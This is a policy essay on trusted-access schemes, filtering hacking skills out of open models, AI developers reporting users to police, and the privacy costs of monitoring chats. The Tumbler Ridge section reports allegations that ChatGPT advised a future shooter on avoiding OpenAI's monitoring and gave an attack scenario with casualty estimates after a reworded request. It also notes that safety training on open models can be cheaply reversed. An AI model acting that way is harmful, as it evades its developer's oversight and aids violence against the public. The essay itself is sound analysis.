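Applicants with a registered company, certified staff and a public record are the easiest to vet. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported that OpenAI initially offered the model only to approved US enterprises, with Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the first. OpenAI said it wanted to reach the scientists and organisations "best positioned to advance human health". A small laboratory in a poor country may not meet that description even if it has an urgent use for the model.

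Some qualified people also fail the checks. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes joining Anthropic's programme at once but being turned down by OpenAI despite passing the identity check. OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case. One post can't establish how common this is, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted removing some Blue members' access because of a technical fault in its own verification process. Those members had to reapply with no guarantee of success.

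The usual defence of these schemes is that they let more people use risky capabilities than a general block would. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting will not prevent all misuse, but argues that vetting and other safeguards together reduce the risk enough to give more defenders access. Security companies add that criminals face no such restrictions. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security firm ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. ArmorCode belongs to Anthropic's programme and has a commercial interest in it, but Lambert's point is a fair argument against blocking defenders altogether.

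OpenAI later extended access to GPT-Rosalind to US government and allied teams working on public health and biodefence, and US university laboratories can now apply through an academic plan. These changes helped institutions more than people working alone, and university laboratories outside the United States still cannot use the academic plan.

Restricted access also leaves the developer in sole charge of admission. The developer writes the rules, assesses applicants, monitors their work and handles complaints. OpenAI can suspend a biology customer without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety, security or its business. A hospital that has built its research around the model has far less leverage than the Pentagon had in its dispute with Anthropic. For the most sensitive security work, Anthropic shares the decision with the US government. This adds a second opinion, but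 does little to reassure a foreign electricity company that wants to test the security of its own grid.

The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* raises a related suspicion, that a few leading companies describe open models as dangerous and their own closed models as the protection. These companies do profit when customers believe this, but there is also evidence of danger. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations. A developer's commercial interest is a better argument for having outsiders review whom it admits than for abandoning vetting.

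Open models also limit how long vetting can keep a capability scarce. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed as well on narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the gap on narrow tasks had been six to ten months. Trusted access can therefore give defenders several months to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools, but people whom the developer excludes don't get this head start.

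### Customers the developer cannot see

Trusted access depends on knowing who is using the model, which is difficult when a cloud company runs it. Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires human review of automated flags, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if Anthropic has exempted them from data retention. On Google's Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. OpenAI offers some Daybreak models through Bedrock but not GPT-Rosalind.

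A similar gap arises when a business has its own users. If a security firm joins Anthropic's programme and offers Claude to its clients through a chat window, Anthropic has vetted the firm but not the people giving Claude instructions. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. The firm's staff may use Claude and deliver finished reports that they have reviewed, or the firm may apply to sell a defensive product that clients cannot direct freely. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and directs companies with outside customers to a partner programme.

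These restrictions protect only the extra capabilities. If one of a business's users misuses ordinary access, banning the whole business would cut off all its other users too.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot ban anyone from using a downloaded copy and receives no logs of its use. Clifford notes that users can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cites a study in which researchers reversed the safety training of several Llama models for under $200.

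A licence gives the developer some legal control. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed, but the requirement doesn't apply to internal use. Such terms may influence an identifiable hosting company, but a criminal who runs the model privately can ignore them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

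If a developer can't control a model after release, it can try to make the model less capable of harm beforehand. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. During development, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

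Moonshot then compared the released version with an unfiltered one, trained without the cuts. In the test, an agent received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed vulnerability in software such as the Linux kernel. It had three attempts to write an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, with the software's usual defences switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

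The cuts thus doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The score rose by 48 percentage points instead of 57. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better tool than K3.

One likely reason is that Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so filtering the new material could not remove what K3 had already learned. A more basic obstacle is that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless data, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, and general programming skill is much of what a hacker needs. Filtering works best for knowledge that is specialised and hard to infer, so it may be more promising for some weapons than for cyberattacks.

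Moonshot's stated aim was modest, in that it did not want an open release to push the limits of cyber capability. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts served that aim on Moonshot's own test, where the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, but the released version did not. However, attackers could already download V4.1-Flash, which did better on the test than the released Kimi, and this reduces the protection the cuts gave.

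Unlike account bans and identity checks, removing knowledge from a model still has some effect when the user is anonymous and offline. However, it also weakens the model for defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. The developer of a closed model can keep the skill in the model and unlock it for vetted users, whereas Moonshot had to choose one level of capability for everybody.

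The choice is also hard to correct. Users can restore missing knowledge through further training or by including it in a prompt. If a serious new danger appears, Moonshot can change the version on its own servers, where it can still monitor customers and close accounts. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the company has much less ability to do any of this once the model's files have spread.

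## Reporting users to the police

Banning a user does not stop them from hurting people, so a developer that fears violence may also alert the police. A developer makes a police referral on its own initiative, not because a court or an investigator has demanded data. Privacy law in Canada and the United States lets companies make such reports in emergencies but generally leaves the decision to them. Much of the current debate is about OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to report a teenager who later committed a mass shooting.

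### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The teenager lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI that includes a conversation from spring 2025 in which she revealed violent thoughts to ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged her account. Human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later said that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for reporting.

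On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. She wounded more than two dozen others, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), and then killed herself. When her name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account she had used, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. The company gave the account to the police.

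In September the US magazine Mother Jones published *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), which quotes the chatbot telling the shooter to "be clever about it". According to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI had banned her first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT allegedly advised her on how to avoid being flagged by OpenAI again. It also declined to give her a scenario of an attack on a college, but answered, with an estimate of casualties, after she slightly reworded the request.

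The magazine did not describe its sources, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Two days later, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist was still waiting for the company's answers. On 8 December, plaintiffs in a US lawsuit filed documents with similar allegations. They claim that the shooter played out the school attack with ChatGPT dozens of times and that the chatbot helped with a weapon part. These claims are still unproven, but it should be possible to settle most of them from OpenAI's logs.

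In February, OpenAI admitted that it had judged a user less dangerous than she was. The later reports suggest that its model also helped her and may have made her harder for the company's monitors to notice. If these claims are true, OpenAI's failure was larger than it first seemed, and reporting more users to the police would not fix the model's behavior.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary set out OpenAI's response on 26 February in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, two days after the company had met him and other ministers. She wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria take into account that a dangerous user may never tell ChatGPT the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under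 the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

The old threshold required planning to be imminent, but the attack came about eight months after the ban. The reviewers could therefore have applied the threshold correctly and still not reported her. O'Leary's letter keeps the phrase "imminent and credible risk", so a company that would now report the June account must be interpreting "imminent" more loosely or giving it less weight. The letter doesn't make clear which other users the company would now report.

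If the revision came several months before the letter, it probably came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", but she did not mention a review of users banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have found the June conversations in time, if OpenAI still had them. It would also have taken much less work than searching all traffic, because reviewers had already flagged the accounts that worried them.

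OpenAI also committed to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that a warning reaches the right force quickly, and to getting better at detecting banned users who return. It promised to direct users in distress to local helplines and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

The second account shows why a ban alone can be a poor response to a possible attack. The company may lose track of the user, and the police still don't know about the threat.

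Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police, unlike OpenAI, could have checked whether they already knew the teenager or whether there were guns in the house. But they might also have left after finding that she had committed no crime.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has reported several users who may never have intended violence. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned him and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, first reported the case in *Anthropic called SFPD over threat against CEO* (2026). The man told the Standard that he had been joking, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Police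 had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. An Anthropic spokesperson described the referral as the company's safeguards process "working as intended".

The other widely reported case began on 26 September, when a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. The sheriff said she explained that she used AI like a "diary".

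Prosecutors charged a Florida woman on 30 September with making a written threat, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (2026). The law applies only to threats made in a way that lets another person view them, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). A paper diary kept in a drawer would presumably not count, but a conversation with Claude might, because Anthropic's reviewers can read it. The defence could argue that she was writing to a machine and expected no human reader.

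Anthropic has made other referrals. On 8 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) described police records that the Standard had reviewed. Anthropic had reported threats against its staff or offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic gave a South Korean user's messages and data to the FBI.

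| User | What the user wrote | Anthropic's assessment | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Oklahoma, June | Would bring a pistol to the office, after a dispute over a refund | Credible, given a criminal record involving violence | Kept his account; says Anthropic was right to report him |
| User in San Francisco, July | Would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | Not credible, according to its analyst | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
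| Man reported in San Francisco, August | Had a rifle and had chosen Amodei as a target | Its employee was not worried for his own safety | Banned; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Woman in Florida, September | Would attack a sheriff's office; later, had a new gun | Severe enough to report | Felony charge |
| Man in South Korea | Threatened the headquarters | Reported to the FBI | Police visited and found nothing dangerous |

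None of these users is known to have attacked anyone, but some of the referrals may still have been justified. A police visit may have deterred someone, and a threat can be a crime even if its author never means to carry it out.

Some reports came so late that they are hard to justify as emergency responses. Anthropic reported the bomb threat a day after the threatened attack, and the rifle threat after more than three days. If the company believed the threats, it waited dangerously long, and if it didn't, it had little urgent reason to give police the users' details. The employee who reported the August threat said the company wanted the incident documented. A record could help if the same person makes more threats later, but that is a much weaker reason to identify a user than a possibly imminent attack.

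In the five San Francisco cases based on chats or support messages, Anthropic gave police details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own staff doubted the threat. But in the August case it would not show police the actual messages, citing internal policy, as Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing for the Prospect, points out. Withholding messages until police obtain a warrant protects privacy, but the surrounding conversation might have shown whether the man was joking, and police already had his name and could go to his door.

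Boguslaw sees the referrals as part of a "pre-crime" approach, in which Anthropic also monitors protests near its executives and recruits analysts to track threats, including activism. Most known referrals concern threats to Anthropic itself, so the company decides what to report in cases where it is the alleged victim. But Boguslaw's evidence about activists comes from a podcast interview and job advertisements, and he does not show that Anthropic searched Claude conversations for political opponents. Anthropic also has reason to fear violence, since Brinsa relays a report that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

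### The threshold as a choice between two errors

A developer that reports every alarming message will send police to people who were joking, venting or writing a crime novel, but it will miss some attackers if it reports only users with explicit, detailed plans.

A simple calculation shows where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that a user will attack if nobody intervenes, a the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H the harm the attack would do, and C the harm of reporting a harmless person. A referral then does more good than harm if

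- p × a × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose one attack is as bad as 1,000 needless police visits, and police prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. Reporting a user is then worthwhile if p, the probability that the user would otherwise carry out an attack, is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%, so a reviewer should report even a user who is 99% likely to be harmless.

This favours reporting freely only if p is high enough, and p can easily be below even 0.5% because nearly everyone who writes about violence is harmless. Suppose that in one year 100 users plan an attack and a million harmless users write something that a monitor flags. All the figures in this example are invented.

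| Criterion | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that concern attackers | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states target, means and timing | 20 | 200 | 9% | 4 |
| Flexible judgement of risk | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 12 |

The flexible criterion leads to about 833 needless reports for each attack it prevents, which is below the limit of 1,000. But the strict criterion already prevents four of those attacks with few needless reports. Switching to the flexible criterion prevents eight more attacks and adds 9,800 needless reports, or 1,225 per additional attack prevented, which is above the limit. A developer that loosens its criteria should therefore compare the additional attacks prevented with the additional needless reports.

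The result is sensitive to these numbers. If reviewers using the flexible criterion reported 8,000 harmless people instead of 10,000, the change would be worthwhile. To make this calculation, a company needs to know how often police found its earlier reports justified. Even then, it will rarely learn about attacks that a police visit prevented.

People also disagree about how much harm a needless report does. The harm was apparently small for the Oklahoma man who accepts that Anthropic was right. But a visit by armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis could end in injury or death. The formula also leaves out the possibility that users who expect the police to read their conversations will stop discussing violent thoughts. Some would then lose a chance to calm down or find help, and the developer would lose the warning.

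Some responses to a worrying conversation are milder than reporting the user to the police. The model can try to calm the user and suggest a helpline, as Claude did after the bomb threat. The developer could also request a welfare check instead of reporting a suspected crime, especially when the user seems more desperate than intent on causing harm. These responses suit uncertain cases better, but they may not be enough if the user already has a weapon and a plan.

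Companies also have an incentive to report too much. Failing to report an attacker can lead to a national scandal and several lawsuits, while a harmless person visited by the police will usually stay silent out of embarrassment. TechSpot suggests that Anthropic does not intend to take any chances after British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI. However, companies want users to trust them with private conversations, which is a reason not to report too readily.

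### What developers publish

O'Leary's letter is unusually informative because it describes a particular decision and how the criteria changed afterwards. But it doesn't define a credible or imminent risk, or give the number of users OpenAI reports. O'Leary promised that the company would work with Canada on its referral criteria, including "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

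Anthropic publishes its legal grounds for sharing data, but these are much broader than a working threshold for reporting users. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its policy on government requests is narrower and, as Dellinger notes, requires valid legal process except in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. An ordinary reader could easily conclude from the second policy that Anthropic would go to the police only about an imminent danger to life, but the privacy policy allows it in other cases too.

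Brinsa complains that Anthropic does not publish who decides whether to report a conversation, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to the conversations it does not report. If the company published even a general standard, such as "We report specific threats against identifiable people", users would know what to expect. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in August or September.

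The best public count of Anthropic's referrals comes from journalists. In early October, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counted at least three conversations that had reached police since August. The San Francisco records and the Florida case together bring the total for 2026 to at least six. The true number could be much higher, because the records come from one city's police and concern threats to one company.

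Even a complete count of referrals would be hard to interpret alone, because ten referrals might mean that a company was careful or that its monitors missed nearly everything. To judge a company's threshold for reporting, outsiders would need to know how many conversations human reviewers read, how many they reported, how long this took, and how often police considered the danger real.

### Laws that could require more

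Governments and plaintiffs are pursuing several ways to take some of this decision away from companies.

| Route | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Makes chatbot companies disclose their criteria for alerting the police, if they have any | Announced in June 2026; still a proposal in late September |
| British Columbia's request | Changes the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI | Request to the federal government, September 2026 |
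| China's generative AI rules | Oblige providers to act on illegal use and report it | In force since August 2023 |
| US lawsuits | Ask courts to recognise a duty to warn | Pending; plaintiffs amended one complaint in December 2026 |

Bill C-34, the Canadian government's online safety bill, would demand the least on this point. A company with vague criteria could publish them unchanged, and one with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Supporters of such a rule can argue that it would expose companies without a plan while leaving difficult cases to trained reviewers. The rule also would not penalise a company for deciding against a referral, so it would add little pressure to report everyone.

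Disclosure doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold. OpenAI could have published its old criteria in full and still not reported the Tumbler Ridge account. Publication might have led experts to challenge the requirement of imminent planning sooner, but only if OpenAI had described it in enough detail. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

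After the Mother Jones investigation, Sharma wrote that companies urgently needed strict, mandatory regulation to protect children, and asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that Carney might have meant the existing bill or a new one.

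The threat of prosecution could influence executives who would treat a fine as a business expense. Criminal charges could also cover what a chatbot told an attacker, as well as the company's failure to report the person. But it is hard to write a fair criminal offence for misjudging a user's intentions. If reviewers risked prosecution for each attacker they missed, they would have a strong incentive to report every doubtful case to the police. An offence limited to executives who knowingly ignored a serious danger would avoid much of this problem, but it would rarely apply.

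China already requires generative AI providers to report illegal use. Under Article 14 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user, for example by issuing a warning or by restricting or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the relevant authorities. The advantage of such a rule is that a company may not close an account over a serious crime without telling the authorities.

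However, the Chinese duty covers illegal activity in general, even when nobody's life is in danger. The same measures ban content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image, so a reporting duty can expose political critics as well as violent criminals. A democratic country could copy the duty but limit it to threats to life. It would still have to define how credible a threat must be, which companies now decide for themselves.

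In the United States, plaintiffs argue that AI companies should have a duty to warn like the one therapists have. The analogy comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student had told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

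OpenAI's position in June 2025 resembled the therapist's in one important respect, because its staff had read the conversations and considered telling the police. The company therefore cannot say that it merely passed along messages it never saw. Many people also confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist, and the Florida woman's "diary" is an example.

The differences favour OpenAI. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess them, whereas a reviewer may see only some text from a stranger. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same California court found no duty to warn when a dangerous young man had threatened to kill an unspecified child. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly discussed a mall but attacked somewhere else, so OpenAI could not have warned her actual victims. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that the company owed a broader duty to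 alert the police, and that the police would probably have prevented the attack. The police were alerted in Tarasoff's case, but she was still killed.

There is also evidence that such duties can backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of danger increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, or because therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate depends on the states being otherwise comparable, and it may not apply to chatbots, since using one is not the same as being in treatment. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

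The lawsuits don't depend entirely on a duty to warn. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*), and both the province and the survivors allege negligence. Florida sued the company in June, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to harms including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A court could reject the comparison with therapists and still hold OpenAI responsible for what its chatbot said.

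If courts accept a duty to warn, they will have to decide whether it covers only dangers a company knows about or also those it should have noticed. The narrower duty would give companies a reason to read fewer conversations, while the broader one would push them to read more. A law that directly ordered companies to search conversations would raise constitutional questions in the United States.

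## The privacy costs of monitoring and ways to reduce them

Before a developer's staff can refer a conversation to the police, they must be allowed to read it, and the developer must usually have stored it. Nearly all the users whose conversations are stored are harmless, and many have typed in things they would tell few others, such as their symptoms, their debts or a client's secrets. How much monitoring exposes these users depends on how long the developer keeps the text, who may read it, and what changes once a classifier flags it.

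### What developers keep and who may read it

Anthropic describes its data retention terms in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) are the equivalent documents for their consumers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
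| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days on business plans | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
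| Business traffic through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days for the Gemini API |

All three companies let consumers keep their chats out of training, but none lets them opt out of safety monitoring. Google is the most explicit about this. Turning off its "Keep Activity" setting stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve the product, but they may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public. Google uses outside contractors as reviewers and separates chats from the user's account before sending them to the contractors. If a reviewer has read a chat, deleting it from the account does not delete Google's copy.

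Flags have longer consequences at Anthropic, where the two-year retention period begins when an automated system marks a chat as a violation, whether or not a person agrees. In the worked example of a monitoring queue, the first monitor wrongly flagged about 50,000 harmless conversations a day. A developer that kept every flagged conversation for two years would hold about 36 million harmless ones (50,000 × 730) and about 660,000 harmful ones. If it kept only those that the second check also flagged, the number of harmless ones would fall to 365,000. The threshold for storing a conversation, which Anthropic does not publish, therefore deserves as much care as the threshold for banning someone.

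The scores kept for seven years contain no text, but they record that a system once flagged someone. After two years the conversation may be gone, so nobody could check whether the flag was justified. ConductAtlas also reads Anthropic's privacy policy as allowing the company to train models on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out of training.

Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can open the conversations it retains from business users of its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Google lets authorised employees assess flagged traffic from the Gemini API. On workplace plans, Google lets the employer's administrators decide whether to keep Gemini conversations for a few months, for several years or indefinitely.

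### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention is available only to business customers whom the developer approves, and the developer still keeps some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store text when the law requires it or when it needs to combat misuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes some products from zero data retention, including its managed agents, which have to remember their earlier work. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even under zero data retention.

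According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, Google's cloud business by default logs prompts for up to 90 days when a classifier detects suspicious activity. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt, and others can apply for an exemption.

The largest exception is Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models, which applies on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. AWS blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer has turned on data sharing with the model's developer.

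Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had warned in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and that it could lose business if its rivals did not adopt it too.

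On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models. Two weeks later Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that this followed pushback from enterprises. Eligible customers can now use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, but only until a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Anthropic may also withdraw the option if it sees misuse.

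OpenAI may make exceptions to its promise by declaring a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers. Under "Private Retention", it then stores their content encrypted on its servers, and no person reads it unless the law requires that. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, it keeps the conversations its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. OpenAI tells the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to innocent customers but also alerts those who are misusing the model.

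### Who else can obtain the records

Stored conversations can reach people outside a company's safety work, such as the police. OpenAI's transparency figures suggest that police requests were rare at first. In the second half of 2024, the company received 71 government requests for user data and handed over information from 132 accounts, Forbes reported in October 2025. The same article described what it called the first known federal warrant in which the government asked OpenAI to identify someone from their prompts. The suspect had shared some of those prompts with an undercover agent.

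These numbers are small for a service that already had hundreds of millions of users, and they are old. Later cases have shown how useful the records can be to prosecutors, as in the arrest of the Florida woman who called her chats a diary.

Company terms can also weaken a user's position in court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man charged with fraud had used Claude to prepare material for his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect the material. He reasoned in part that the defendant could not reasonably expect his conversations to stay confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose them to the authorities.

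A civil lawsuit affected the privacy of far more people than the police requests did. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI could then no longer delete erased and temporary chats as it had promised. Its terms had always made an exception for legal obligations, but few users probably expected the exception to cover nearly everyone at once.

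OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. The court then ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names protects privacy less in conversations than in most records, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in the text. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

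A breach can expose users' conversations without a court order. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories. Deleting text early is the surest protection against such accidents.

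Insiders are harder to guard against because some of them need access to do their jobs. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the accounts of the country's critics. Anthropic's access log would help catch someone like this, but only after they had read the conversation.

### Whether people hold back

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes what people look up comes from studies of Edward Snowden's revelations about US government monitoring in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell abruptly and then kept declining. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Marthews and Tucker, found that Google users also became less likely to search for terms they thought might get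 them into trouble with the US government.

Reading about terrorism is legal, and journalists, students and worried citizens have reasons to do it, so the drop in traffic included a loss of legitimate reading. But these studies concern government surveillance that had just become a huge news story. A chatbot user who accepted a privacy policy without reading it may not feel watched, and people plainly still confide in chatbots.

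For AI models, the clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from businesses. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule, customers who understood it kept sensitive work away from Fable 5 or didn't use the model. They had lawyers to read the terms and another supplier to turn to. Individuals may not react the same way, but it would be wrong to treat their silence as consent. Referrals to the police could change individuals' behaviour faster than any retention period, because newspapers report arrests.

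### Limits on compulsory monitoring

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. A company does not violate it by deciding for itself to scan its users' chats, but may become the government's agent if it searches on the government's behalf.

*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) shows that a private company's search can count as a government search even when the law doesn't require it. Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests after some lesser incidents. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results, but it upheld the testing as a reasonable safety measure. Compulsory monitoring of chatbots would therefore not automatically be unlawful. However, the government would have to justify searching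 everyone's conversations without a warrant, and few users are in a situation comparable to that of a train driver after a crash.

Congress avoided the problem in its law on child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes reports to police, but the law states that it does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material. Courts have relied on this to treat companies' scanning as a private search rather than a government one, so prosecutors can use the results as evidence. Voluntary searching still produces many reports. OpenAI sent the clearinghouse 75,027 in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024.

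If Congress required the searches, a judge might exclude the evidence, and the people the law was meant to catch could go free. A law ordering developers to search chats for planned violence would carry the same risk. Canada's Bill C-34 shows one way to avoid it, since requiring developers to disclose their criteria does not require them to search.

The doctrine protects users from the government, but it also encourages companies to read more of what users write. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's images to known abuse material, and Google reported them without anyone there opening them. A federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to view them. Other appeals courts have been more lenient about such matches. A classifier's flag on a conversation is weaker evidence than a match with a known image, so a developer that wants its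 referral to survive a legal challenge has a reason to let an employee read the conversation first.

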